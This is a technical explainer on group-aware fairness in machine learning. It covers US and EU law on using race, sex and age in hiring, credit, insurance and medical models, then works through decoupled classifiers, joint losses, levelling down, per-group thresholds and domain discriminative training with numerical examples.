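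Regulation B prohibits lenders from asking applicants for their race or sex, except for mortgages and in a few other cases. Many lenders that want to check a model for gaps between groups therefore estimate race and sex from other data. This practice is not banned, but when several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could continue it, the agency declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

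### Medicine

Doctors routinely consider a patient's age and sex, and no federal statute prohibits a model from using them. Wang and colleagues write that using a sensitive attribute to improve accuracy can be both legal and ethical in health care but can be illegal in hiring.

The main limit is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals. A regulation published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper flowcharts for triage as well as software, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

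Since May 2025, this regulation has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, sex or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The duty to reduce risk suggests that the regulation does not forbid such inputs outright.

Decoupled classifiers clearly fall under these duties, because the patient's recorded sex or race selects the model. A group-blind X-ray model takes no such input, even if its developers know that it could infer race from the image. Domain discriminative training falls in between, because it takes only the image but estimates the patient's group from it. A cautious hospital would treat it as covered, since the general ban on discrimination applies to every tool anyway.

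In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the regulation, all of them concerning gender identity. HHS, the US health department, lists those parts in its *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) and confirms that the others remain in force. The section on decision support tools is not on the list.

The department has nevertheless narrowed what it treats as racial discrimination. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI. A hospital must still look for tools that use race, but the department may now be less likely to act against a hospital whose tool produces an unintended racial gap.

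### Race after the 2023 admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling rests on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which applies to public bodies, and on Title VI, which also applies to private hospitals that receive federal money.

The case concerned university admissions, and the Court did not rule on medical prediction, but two of its objections would still apply to a race-specific model. It criticised the universities' racial categories as arbitrary, for example because "Asian" combined South Asians with East Asians, and it rejected the assumption that people of one race think alike. A hospital could answer that, unlike admitting one university applicant, diagnosing one patient better takes nothing from another. It would also need evidence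 that race improved the predictions and that no measurement more direct than race would work as well.

Public bodies can defend using sex or age more easily than using race. Courts require them to show that their use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, but require an "exceedingly persuasive justification" for sex and only a rational basis for age. A public hospital with a separate model for women therefore faces less legal risk than one with a separate model for Black patients, even if both models improve accuracy equally.

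### Whether training-only use is safer

Disparate learning processes are legally appealing because two applicants with the same features get the same score regardless of their group, so nobody can show that the model would have treated an applicant differently if they had belonged to another group.

*Ricci* gives this argument some support. The Court wrote that before employers give a test, they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Choosing a training objective is arguably the same kind of design work. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a comparable approach to school admissions. Fairfax County, Virginia, had replaced a selective school's entrance exam with a race-neutral policy that reserved places for top students from each middle school, partly to increase diversity. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

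Disparate treatment depends on why an institution acted, and even a procedure that ignores group membership can be adopted for a group-based reason. New Haven discarded every firefighter's test results, but it lost in court because its reason for doing so was race. In the hair-length example of Lipton and colleagues, a rejected man could cite the training objective as evidence of such a reason, because it explicitly rewarded the model for hiring more women. Since *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), he would need no stronger evidence than a woman in the same position.

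The new credit rules make the problem worse because they still prohibit neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. Read literally, this could cover a disparate learning process that equalises approval rates by favouring features more common among women. A lender that used sex in training only to make the predictions equally accurate would have a stronger defence, because it did not set out to approve more people of either sex. In July 2025, the Justice Department gave recipients of federal money a similar warning about proxies, in guidance that does not bind the courts.

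Training-only use is still the safer choice in hiring and credit, because open use of race or sex is almost always unlawful there, while the law on training-only use is unsettled. The Supreme Court has yet to decide whether using race only to train an algorithm counts as disparate treatment. The risk is lowest when developers fix the objective before they score any real applicants and can justify it by accuracy. The risk is much higher if they see who would be selected, dislike the racial balance and retrain, since that resembles what New Haven did. In medicine, the choice matters less legally because the law does not require a group-blind model.

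### The European Union

EU institutions that use a sensitive attribute at prediction time have to satisfy two bodies of law. Data protection law governs whether they may process the attribute, and equality law governs whether they may treat people differently because of it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may process this data only under an exception in Article 9, for example if the person gives explicit consent or the data is needed for a medical diagnosis. Sex and age are not on the list, so processing them requires only an ordinary legal basis.

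Developers cannot easily avoid Article 9 by inferring an attribute. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the article's extra protection covers data that reveal a special category indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. The same principle would probably apply to a network that estimates ethnicity from an image, which matters for domain discriminative training.

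The EU's AI Act also permits the use of sensitive personal data for work on bias. Article 10(5) originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

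Article 4a allows an organisation to process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The organisation may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had pressed for tight limits in a joint opinion of January 2026.

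Article 4a permits using sensitive data to examine and repair a model, which fits training-only use reasonably well but fits decoupled classifiers badly. A system that selects a model by ethnicity needs each new person's ethnicity for as long as it operates, whereas Article 4a requires the data to be deleted once the repair is done. A hospital that wanted to predict with ethnicity would have to rely on another exception, most plausibly the GDPR's exception for medical diagnosis.

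Organisations can already use the new permission, although many of the duties it supports start later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, also prohibits lenders from using special-category data to assess whether a consumer can repay a loan. A consumer credit model therefore cannot use ethnicity at prediction time, even if it would improve accuracy.

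Under the EU's equality directives, an employer can't use statistics to justify treating someone less favourably because of race or sex, though there are narrow exceptions for genuine job requirements. Differences in treatment by age are easier to justify. The ban on racial discrimination extends to health care, but a separate model that improves diagnosis for every group arguably treats nobody less favourably.

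### Insurance

Insurers have used group-specific prediction the longest, and the EU has restricted it more than most of the United States has. A 2004 directive required equal premiums and benefits for men and women but let member states exempt insurers that had accurate statistics showing that sex affected risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer association, the EU Court of Justice struck down that exemption, effective 21 December 2012. The court held that an exemption without an end date contradicted the legislature's own goal of equal treatment, and it did not dispute the statistics.

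Insurers may still use risk factors that correlate with sex if they predict risk in their own right. The European Commission's guidance on the ruling gives the example of engine size in car insurance, which remains acceptable even though men tend to drive more powerful cars.

In the United States, the states regulate most insurance pricing. Many allow life insurers to charge men and women different premiums, while California prohibits this in car insurance. Federal law allows premiums for health insurance bought by individuals and small employers to vary with age, within limits, but not with sex.

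The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Area | US: attribute used at prediction | US: attribute used only in training | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Race unlawful; sex unlawful apart from narrow job requirements; no group-specific cutoffs | Unsettled; safer before applicants are scored | Race and sex unlawful apart from narrow job requirements; age sometimes justifiable |
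| Credit | Race and sex unlawful; age lawful in a sound scoring system that does not penalise people aged 62 or over | Unsettled; intentional proxies unlawful | Ethnicity unavailable for consumer credit assessment; less favourable terms by sex unlawful |
| Insurance | Varies by state; individual health premiums may reflect age but not sex | Varies by state | Sex unlawful in individual premiums and benefits; age generally lawful |
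| Medicine | Generally lawful if not discriminatory; hospitals must identify and mitigate risks; race least certain | Generally lawful; ban on discrimination still applies | Sex and age generally lawful for diagnosis; ethnicity needs a GDPR exception |

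## Training a separate classifier for each group

Where the law permits a group-aware classifier, as it generally does in medicine, decoupling lets developers build one with the learning algorithms they already use. The method, introduced by Dwork and colleagues, addresses a weakness that many single models have even when they receive the group as an input.

### Why adding the group as an input is not enough

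The weakness is clearest in the case mentioned earlier, where one feature predicts opposite outcomes in two groups. Suppose the feature x is 0 or 1 and the four combinations of feature and group are equally common.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Negative | Positive |
| Group 2 | Positive | Negative |

A linear classifier that receives both facts computes the score w·x + v·g + b, where g is the group number, and predicts "positive" if the score is at least 0. Labeling group 1 correctly requires a higher score at x = 1 than at x = 0, so w must be positive, but group 2 requires the opposite, so w must be negative. The term v·g can't resolve this conflict because it shifts all of a group's scores by the same amount. With a positive w, the classifier can label all of group 1 correctly, but it can label at most half of group 2 correctly, by giving every member the same label.

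Adding the product x·g as another input would solve the problem, because the effect of x could then differ between the groups. Dwork and colleagues point out that for linear models, adding such a product for every feature is equivalent to training a separate classifier for each group. Decoupling also lets the effects of features differ between groups in other kinds of model.

### The cost of coupling

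The *cost of coupling* measures how much a family of models can lose by having to use one model for everyone. The family might be all linear classifiers that take the group as an input. For a given population, compare the lowest loss that one model from the family can reach with the lowest loss from one model per group. The cost of coupling is the largest possible difference over all populations:

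max over populations of [lowest loss with one model − lowest loss with one model per group].

In the table above, a single linear classifier gets at most three of the four combinations right, while two classifiers get all four, so the cost of coupling for linear classifiers is at least 1/4. The same table gives this bound for linear regression with squared error. Neither x nor g is correlated with the outcome, so the best single regression predicts 1/2 for everyone, and its squared error is 1/4. For linear regression the cost of coupling is exactly 1/4, because predicting 1/2 for everyone gives that loss in any population with yes-or-no outcomes.

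Decision trees of limited size can still have this problem, even though they can branch on the group. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, the full version of the paper. Suppose a tree may have at most eight leaves, and the outcome is positive if an odd number of four yes-or-no features are "yes". The fourth feature is the group, and all combinations are equally common.

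With one tree per group, each tree only has to check the other three features, so eight leaves are enough to classify everyone in its group correctly. A single tree would need sixteen. If a single tree has only eight leaves, any leaf that doesn't check all four features is wrong half the time, because the unchecked feature is equally likely to make either label correct. A leaf that does check all four covers at most 1/16 of the population, so eight of them cover at most half. At least half the population therefore ends up in leaves that are wrong half the time, and the error rate is at least 1/4.

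A positive cost of coupling also implies a conflict between groups. The overall loss is the average of the groups' losses, weighted by size. If separate models beat every shared model by 1/4 on average, then under any shared model, at least one group could lower its loss by 1/4 or more with a model of its own. The cost of coupling is defined for the worst possible population, so a bound of 1/4 does not predict how much a shared model would increase the loss in a real one. The benefit of splitting, a related measure, is calculated for a particular population.

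### Choosing one model per group

The most accurate model for each group is not always the best combination, because an institution may also care about how the groups' results compare. It expresses this in a joint loss, which takes everyone's group, true outcome and decision and returns one number. An ordinary loss adds up a penalty for each person, whereas a joint loss can also depend on totals. For example, a college with 100 places could set the loss to the error rate if it admits exactly 100 people and to 1, the worst possible value, otherwise. For demographic parity between two groups, the joint loss could be

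(1 − w) × overall error rate + w × difference between the groups' positive rates,

where w is the weight on fairness. (Dwork and colleagues use the letter λ, which stands for the weight on accuracy in some of their formulas and the weight on fairness in others.)

The candidate classifiers for each group differ in how many people they classify as positive. Developers usually produce them by training one scoring model per group and varying its threshold. They record each candidate's error rate and positive rate, calculate the joint loss for every combination of one candidate per group, and keep the combination with the lowest loss.

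Suppose the hospital's developers train three models for each sex and test them on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with the same base rates as before (20% and 10%). The figures are again invented.

| Model | Patients flagged | Error rate | Sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, strict | 100 | 12% | 55% |
| Men, medium | 200 | 10% | 25% |
| Men, lenient | 300 | 14% | 10% |
| Women, strict | 50 | 6% | 55% |
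| Women, medium | 100 | 6% | 30% |
| Women, lenient | 200 | 12% | 10% |

The last column follows from the other two and the base rate, because

missed patients, as a share of the group = (error rate + base rate − positive rate) / 2.

For the medium men's model, this is (10% + 20% − 20%) / 2 = 5% of all men, or 25% of sick men.

Suppose doctors can recheck at most 300 patients, and the hospital wants to minimize the miss rate of whichever sex has the higher one. Of the nine combinations, the two medium models do best. Together they flag 300 patients, with a worst miss rate of 30%. If the doctors could recheck 400 patients, the hospital would do best to keep the medium model for men and switch to the lenient one for women, which lowers the worst miss rate to 25%. The developers can find this combination by searching the table again, without retraining any models.

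The search is easy for two groups, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more groups. With 100 thresholds per group, two groups give 10,000 combinations and five give 10 billion. An institution that decides in advance how many people to select from each group avoids the search, because it can train each group's model separately to select that number.

### What monotonicity guarantees

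A joint loss is *monotonic* if, when the number of positive predictions in each group is fixed, raising a group's error rate never lowers the loss. The number is fixed because greater accuracy then has no downside. For example, if the men's model must flag exactly 200 men, replacing a healthy man on the list with a sick one removes both a false alarm and a missed diagnosis.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, for a monotonic joint loss, the algorithm finds the best possible combination of separate models on the training data. For each group's model in the best combination, the learner has found one with the same number of positives and no more errors. Substituting these models cannot raise a monotonic loss, so the combination that the algorithm returns is at least as good.

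The proof assumes that the learner finds the most accurate model for every possible number of positives, which practical learners only approximate. Dwork and colleagues show that if small changes in error and positive rates cause only small changes in the loss, the gap to the best achievable loss on new people shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The guarantee covers only the joint loss, so a group may still do better with the pooled classifier, which violates rationality, or with another group's model, which violates envy-freeness.

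Many fairness goals are compatible with monotonicity, including demographic parity, equal numbers from each group, and the hospital's goal of lowering the worst miss rate. The goal of equal miss rates is an exception. The medium models miss 25% of sick men and 30% of sick women. A worse men's model that also flagged 200 men, but caught 140 of the sick ones instead of 150, would raise the men's miss rate to 30% and close the gap. Ten more sick men would go undiagnosed, ten more healthy men would get a false alarm, and no woman would be better off.

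### Levelling down

Reducing a gap in this way, by making predictions worse for the better-served group, is called *levelling down*. To show when a joint loss favours it, Dwork and colleagues analyse a loss that combines the error rates of two groups, e₁ and e₂, with the difference between them:

(1 − w)(e₁ + e₂) + w|e₁ − e₂|.

Suppose the best available models have error rates of 10% for the first group and 30% for the second. A developer could raise the first group's error rate to 30% by randomly changing some of the predictions for that group.

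| Weight on fairness (w) | Loss with errors of 10% and 30% | Loss with errors of 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

At a weight of 0.75, the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.15 although nobody gets better predictions. At 0.5 the change gains nothing, and below that it raises the loss. The turning point is easier to see if the same loss is written as

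2w × (the larger error rate) + (1 − 2w)(e₁ + e₂).

At w = 0.5, only the worse-served group's error rate counts. Above 0.5, the total error has a negative weight, so the loss is no longer monotonic. At 0.8, tossing a coin for everyone gives a lower loss (0.20) than the original models (0.24). A strict requirement of equal error rates has the same effect as a very large w.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that a good measure of unfairness can be a bad objective. They imagine a teacher who plans a term's lessons to close a gap between two groups of students. If no lesson plan can bring the weaker group up to the stronger group's level in one term, a teacher who gives the gap too much weight will deliberately teach the stronger group badly. Dwork and colleagues accept that equal error rates might still matter most in settings where people would prefer a lottery to any inequality.

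Methods that aim at parity have levelled down in practice. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise malignant lesions in Ham10000, a collection of skin images. An ordinary pooled network had an AUC of about 0.855 for one sex and 0.828 for the other. A method that removes information about sex from the image features cut the gap from 0.028 to 0.008, but it lowered the AUC for both sexes, to about 0.825 and 0.818.

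*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises researchers for accepting such results without justifying them. The levelling-down objection in moral philosophy is that strict egalitarians, who judge justice by equality alone, must prefer everyone being equally badly off to some people being better off than others. Egalitarians can answer that equality is one value among several, so levelling down may be better in one respect but still wrong overall. But a hospital that has promised to do patients no harm would struggle to defend missing ten more sick men to narrow the gap.

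### Borrowing data from other groups

Splitting the data leaves each model with fewer examples, which is a serious problem for small groups. Dwork and colleagues therefore use *transfer learning*, which means using data from one setting to improve a model for another. Each group's model trains on everyone's data, but examples from other groups count for less. For a group with n examples, when the other groups have m, the learner minimises

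n × (error rate on the group) + θ × m × (error rate on the others),

with θ between 0 and 1. Setting θ to 0 ignores the other groups, and setting it to 1 gives their examples full weight. At θ = 0.1, 9,000 examples from other groups count as much as 900 of the group's own.

The best θ depends on how similar the groups are. Dwork and colleagues measure this by Δ, a limit on how much the advantage of one model over another can vary between groups. If Δ is 0.2 and model A beats model B by 15 percentage points among men, A can lose to B by at most 5 points among women. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's error rate on the group exceeds the best achievable one by no more than

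[√(2(n + θ²m) × ln(2|C|/δ)) + θmΔ] / (n + θm),

where |C| is the number of models the learner can choose from. The square root reflects chance variation in a limited sample, which more data reduces. The term θmΔ reflects the risk that the other groups' data point to the wrong model.

For example, suppose a group has 500 examples, the others have 9,500, the learner chooses among a million models, δ is 0.05 and Δ is 0.2. Using only the group's own data gives a bound of 26 percentage points, and giving every example full weight gives 25. Setting θ to about 1/8 lowers the bound to 23. These bounds are too loose to predict real error rates, but they show why partial weight can be better than either extreme.

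Once a group has at least 2 ln(2|C|/δ) / Δ² examples, the bound is lowest at θ = 0, so the group no longer benefits from the other groups' data. This threshold rises as the groups become more alike, from about 875 examples at Δ = 0.2 to about 14,000 at Δ = 0.05.

The paper's formula for the best θ seems to contain a misprint, since it gives about 4.4 in the example above and θ cannot exceed 1. Developers can instead minimise the bound numerically, but this requires Δ, which is rarely known. In their experiments, Dwork and colleagues chose θ by cross-validation, training with different values and keeping the one that worked best on data they had held back. A later method, recursive decoupling, also chooses which groups get their own model.

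### Tests on tabular data and images

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data sets from OpenML, a public repository. They compared three kinds of linear regression: one without the sensitive attribute, one with it as an input, and a separate regression for each group that also used the other group's data at a lower weight. The loss was the average of the two groups' squared errors, so a small group counted as much as a large one.

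The experiments had no designated sensitive attributes, so the stand-in for each data set was the first yes-or-no feature with at least 100 examples of each value. Features with more than two categories were made yes-or-no by separating the most common category from the rest. The stand-in was sex in two data sets, but in others it was a wife's education, a car's purchase price or the row of the white king on a chessboard.

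Training a separate regression for each group reduced the loss on many data sets and increased it on far fewer. Without transfer learning, however, a single regression that received the attribute did significantly better than separate ones on a number of data sets. Splitting the data can therefore increase the loss more than the extra flexibility reduces it, even with at least 100 examples in every group.

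Dwork and colleagues announce 47 data sets and say that 45 remained after exclusions, but their appendix lists 47 and omits the error rates they said it would contain. Linear regression is also a favourable case for decoupling, because a single regression cannot learn that a feature has different effects in different groups unless the developer adds terms that multiply the feature by group membership.

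Dwork and colleagues ran a smaller test for a particular kind of mistake, in which a classifier ranks members of a minority highly when they resemble the majority. The task was to recognise suits in photographs. The 506 pictures of suits showed 462 men and 44 women, while the 1,295 pictures without suits were split almost evenly between the sexes. They trained one linear classifier for everyone and then one for each sex, using features from an existing image network. Both separate classifiers used all the pictures without suits, so only the pictures of suits were divided by sex.

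Eight of the ten women ranked most likely to be wearing a suit were the same under both approaches. Of the other two in the single classifier's top ten, one wore a tuxedo and the other a blazer, which are more typical of the men's pictures. Adding each person's sex as an input did not change that classifier's top ten. Overall accuracy was 94.5% with either approach, and the single classifier found one more suit. Dwork and colleagues call the result anecdotal, and two photographs are very little evidence.

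Tan and colleagues provide better evidence for images. They trained one network on everyone to extract image features, then trained a separate linear classifier on those features for each group. On Harvard-GF, a dataset of eye scans for detecting glaucoma with similar numbers of men and women, this raised the AUC for the worse-served sex from 0.805 to 0.842. On chest X-rays, it barely changed overall AUC. On skin images, the AUC for the worst-served age group fell from 0.751 to 0.737. Tan and colleagues attribute these differences to how evenly the groups are represented in each dataset. That is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in disease and image type, so these results can't isolate the effect of group balance.

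Their own method trains the network to compute more distinct features for each group, then decides for each group whether to use that group's model or the pooled one. One version picks the combination of models that minimises the gap between groups, with some weight on overall accuracy, which is in effect a joint loss. It rejects any combination that makes a group less accurate than under the pooled classifier.

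The limit still allows some levelling down. In one run on the eye scans, both sexes had a better model available than the pooled classifier. The selection gave the worse-served sex its own model but kept the other on the pooled classifier, with an AUC of 0.820 instead of 0.831, because that reduced the gap from 0.010 to 0.002. Neither sex did worse than with the pooled classifier, but half the patients missed an improvement that the developers had already built. The other version gives each group whichever model does better for it, so it used both new models in that run.

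### Choosing an operating point for each group

Every threshold on a score produces a true positive rate and a false positive rate, which together are called an *operating point*. The operating points for all thresholds form the ROC curve. Each group has its own curve, even if all groups share the same model. Setting a separate threshold for each group selects a point on that group's existing curve, while training a separate model for each group can change the curve. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) considers both options.

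A worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows what separate thresholds can and cannot do. The example uses a calibrated score and base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| False negative rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
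| Flagged people who are true positives | 73.1% | 68.5% | 53.9% |

Lowering group B's threshold makes the error rates nearly equal. But flagged members of group B are now much less likely to have the predicted outcome than flagged members of group A, and overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%.

More elaborate methods may not do better. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six data sets, five of them from a US census survey, to compare ways of equalising error rates. Earlier comparisons had often been unfair, because a method can look good if it starts from a better model or permits a larger gap between groups' error rates. Cruz and Hardt corrected for this by "unprocessing" each model, choosing new thresholds for accuracy alone, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores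 and set thresholds for each group. At every permitted gap, this matched or beat all the other methods they tested.

Cruz and Hardt did not include decoupled classifiers among those methods, so their study does not show that separate models are unnecessary. It does give developers a strong baseline that takes little compute. The study covered only tabular data, not images or text. On tabular data, flexible learners such as gradient boosting, which combines many small trees, probably come close to the true probabilities, so the cost of coupling should be small.

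Separate thresholds can also equalise the coverage of *prediction sets* across groups. A prediction set is a list of possible labels, such as "pneumonia or healthy", and its coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the correct one. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that the choice of thresholds affected the worst-served group's coverage far more than the choice of training method. The improvement came with longer lists. In one test on bird photographs, the worst group's average list grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. Equal coverage can therefore still leave one group with less useful answers, since a list like "pneumonia or healthy" doesn't tell a doctor which is correct.

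### Several criteria at once

An institution may want small gaps between groups on several fairness criteria at once. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, first work out which combinations of true and false positive rates each group's scores can achieve, including by choosing randomly between thresholds. They then find the most accurate combination that satisfies all the limits on the gaps, and randomise some of the model's decisions to reach it.

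On COMPAS data, the method limited the gaps between groups to about 5 percentage points on four measures: the positive rate, the true positive rate, the false positive rate, and the share of flagged people who reoffend. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. Even a method given the test answers reached only 62% under these limits, so most of the loss came from the limits. On census data with five groups, the same limits reduced accuracy from 79% to 69%. The final step randomly changed about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on the census data. Some defendants would therefore get a different label by chance, which a court would find hard to explain to them.

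Any gap that developers leave out of the objective can grow. In another test on the census data, Jiang and Dobriban limited the gaps in the true positive rate and in the reliability of positive and negative predictions, but not the gap in the false positive rate. That gap rose from 9 to 57 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 78% to 57%.

For some fairness criteria, the most accurate rule is not a simple score threshold in every group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) looks for the most accurate rule under *sufficiency*, which requires people with the same label, high risk or low risk, to have the same probability of reoffending in every group. On COMPAS, the best rule labels Black defendants high risk at scores of 5 or above. No threshold gives the best rule for white defendants, though a threshold of 6 comes closest.

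Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that group-specific thresholds are optimal for a wider range of criteria than earlier theorems covered. But some of these thresholds are upper limits, which select the people with the lowest probabilities. At the hospital in the first example, 67% of flagged men were ill, compared with 47% of flagged women. The hospital could equalize these percentages by flagging men who are probably healthy in place of men who are probably ill. A monotonic joint loss rules this out because, for a given number of flags, flagging patients who are less likely to be ill leads to more errors.

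### When only the scores are available

An institution that buys its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it can fit a small model for each group on top of the vendor's scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this form of decoupling with 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, Canada. They built a model to predict which students would complete their programme, then treated it as a vendor's model that they couldn't retrain. For each group, they fitted a logistic regression whose only input was the model's score.

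This changed almost nothing. Error rates by sex and by residency stayed the same to three decimal places. The largest change for any age group was among struggling students over 35, where the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 66.8% to 68.1%. The original scores were already calibrated, so there was little to correct. A regression on the score alone also lacks the main advantage of separate models, which is that they can learn when a feature means something different in one group. It cannot learn this because the features are not among its inputs.

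The version that McConvey and colleagues wrote also handled small groups badly, predicting that no member of a group with fewer than 20 examples would succeed. This default is a matter of implementation, since Dwork and colleagues' down-weighting is meant to avoid such cases and a developer could also fall back on the pooled classifier. But an institution that never looks at its smallest groups might not notice the problem.

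McConvey and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold for each group so that the system would predict success for 50% of each group. The rates came out nearly equal, but the system flagged about half of all students as at risk, when the college's advisers could support roughly 8% to 25%. A joint loss that included the advisers' capacity, like the hospital's limit of 300 second looks, would have ruled out those thresholds.

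## Domain discriminative training and its domain-independent variant

Unlike separate models, a network built by domain discriminative training learns from every group's data and needs no group label at prediction time. Wang and colleagues designed the method for images where the answer is correlated with something that should not matter, such as the gender of the person pictured.

An ordinary classifier for N classes has N outputs. Its last step, a softmax, turns the network's scores into N probabilities that add up to 1. With D domains, domain discriminative training uses N × D outputs. For example, if there are ten kinds of object and two domains, colour and greyscale, the network has 20 outputs, and "cat" becomes "colour cat" and "greyscale cat". Developers can then correct each output separately before adding the two cat outputs together.

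### Deriving the correction

Write P_tr for probabilities in the training data and P_te for probabilities where the network will be used. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class y and domain d for an image x is

P_te(y, d | x) ∝ P_te(x | y, d) × P_te(y, d).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The missing factor is the same for every combination, so it does not affect which one wins.

Now assume that greyscale cats look the same in use as they did in training, even if they are more or less common, and likewise for every other combination. Then P_te(x | y, d) equals P_tr(x | y, d). Applying Bayes' theorem to the training data shows that this is proportional to P_tr(y, d | x) / P_tr(y, d), so

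P_te(y, d | x) ∝ P_tr(y, d | x) × P_te(y, d) / P_tr(y, d).

If all combinations are equally common in use, P_te(y, d) is a constant and drops out. This leaves the network's output divided by the combination's share of the training data, which is prior shift correction. Wang and colleagues took the formula from a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker on adjusting classifiers to new conditions.

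Suppose ten classes are equally common in training, 95% of the cat images are in colour and 95% of the dog images are in greyscale. Greyscale cats are then 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, of the training images. Given a greyscale photograph of a cat, the network assigns zero probability to the eight classes other than cat and dog.

| Output | Network's probability | Share of training images | Probability ÷ share |
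|---|---|---|---|
| Colour cat | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| Greyscale cat | 0.35 | 0.005 | 70.0 |
| Colour dog | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2.0 |
| Greyscale dog | 0.63 | 0.095 | 6.6 |

Before the correction, "dog" scores 0.64 and "cat" scores 0.36. Afterwards, "cat" scores 70.1 and "dog" scores 8.6, which gives "cat" a probability of 89%. The training data had 19 greyscale dogs for every greyscale cat, so an output of 0.35 for "greyscale cat" was strong evidence of a cat.

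### When the correction goes wrong

The correction depends heavily on small probabilities being accurate. In this example, the answer would still be "cat" if the network had given greyscale cats only 6% and greyscale dogs 92%. But neural networks are often overconfident. If this one had given greyscale cats 0.1%, the answer would have been wrong even after dividing by 0.005.

It also fails if a combination of class and domain looks different in use than it did in training. For example, if a hospital's few X-rays of young patients with pneumonia all came from one old scanner, the network may have learned to recognise the scanner rather than the disease.

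In medicine, the assumption about how common each combination will be is the most likely to cause trouble. The hospital in the first example has equal numbers of men and women, with pneumonia base rates of 20% and 10%. If an X-ray is clearly a woman's but contains no evidence for or against pneumonia, her estimated risk depends on what the developers assume about future patients.

| Assumption about future patients | Her estimated risk |
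|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 10% |
| Pneumonia equally common in both sexes, at 15% | 15% |
| All four combinations equally common | 50% |

If women really have pneumonia half as often as men, the first row is right and the correction makes the estimate worse. The correction makes sense when the correlation is an artifact of data collection, or when the developers want to ignore it.

In the hospital's case, the standard correction in effect sets a separate threshold for each sex. It multiplies a man's odds of pneumonia by 4 and a woman's by 9, so the corrected risk passes 50% when a man's original risk passes 20% or a woman's passes 10%. A hospital might want such thresholds, for instance to bring the miss rates for men and women closer together, but it should choose them openly rather than get them from a default setting.

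### Domain-independent training

A domain discriminative network has to learn to tell colour images of cats from greyscale ones, which does not help it tell cats from dogs. Training also penalises it for getting the domain wrong when the class is obvious. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, domain-independent training, which does not require the network to distinguish between domains.

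The network uses the same feature layers for every image, and each domain has its own output layer on top of them. In training, a colour image adjusts the shared layers and the colour output layer, but not the greyscale one. The idea comes from decoupled classifiers, but here images from all domains contribute to the features.

At prediction, the developers have to turn two sets of outputs into one answer. They could use only the layer for the image's domain, or weight the layers by the probability of each domain, which has the same effect when the domain is obvious. Taking the most confident answer from either layer is risky because separately trained layers are often overconfident to different degrees.

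Wang and colleagues instead add up the raw scores that each layer produces before the softmax:

ŷ = the class y with the largest value of Σ_d s(y, d, x).

Adding scores gives the same ranking as multiplying the layers' probabilities, so opposite biases can cancel. In the cat example, the photograph is about 10.6 times as typical of greyscale cats as of greyscale dogs (70 divided by 6.6). The greyscale layer was trained on 19 dogs for every cat, so its odds on a cat are 10.6 / 19, or about 0.56 to 1, and on its own it predicts "dog". The colour layer was trained on 19 cats for every dog. If it rates the animal's shape as twice as typical of a cat as of a dog, its odds on a cat are 2 × 19, or 38 to 1. The factors of 19 cancel without having to be estimated, so multiplying the two odds gives about 21 to 1, the same as 10.6 × 2.

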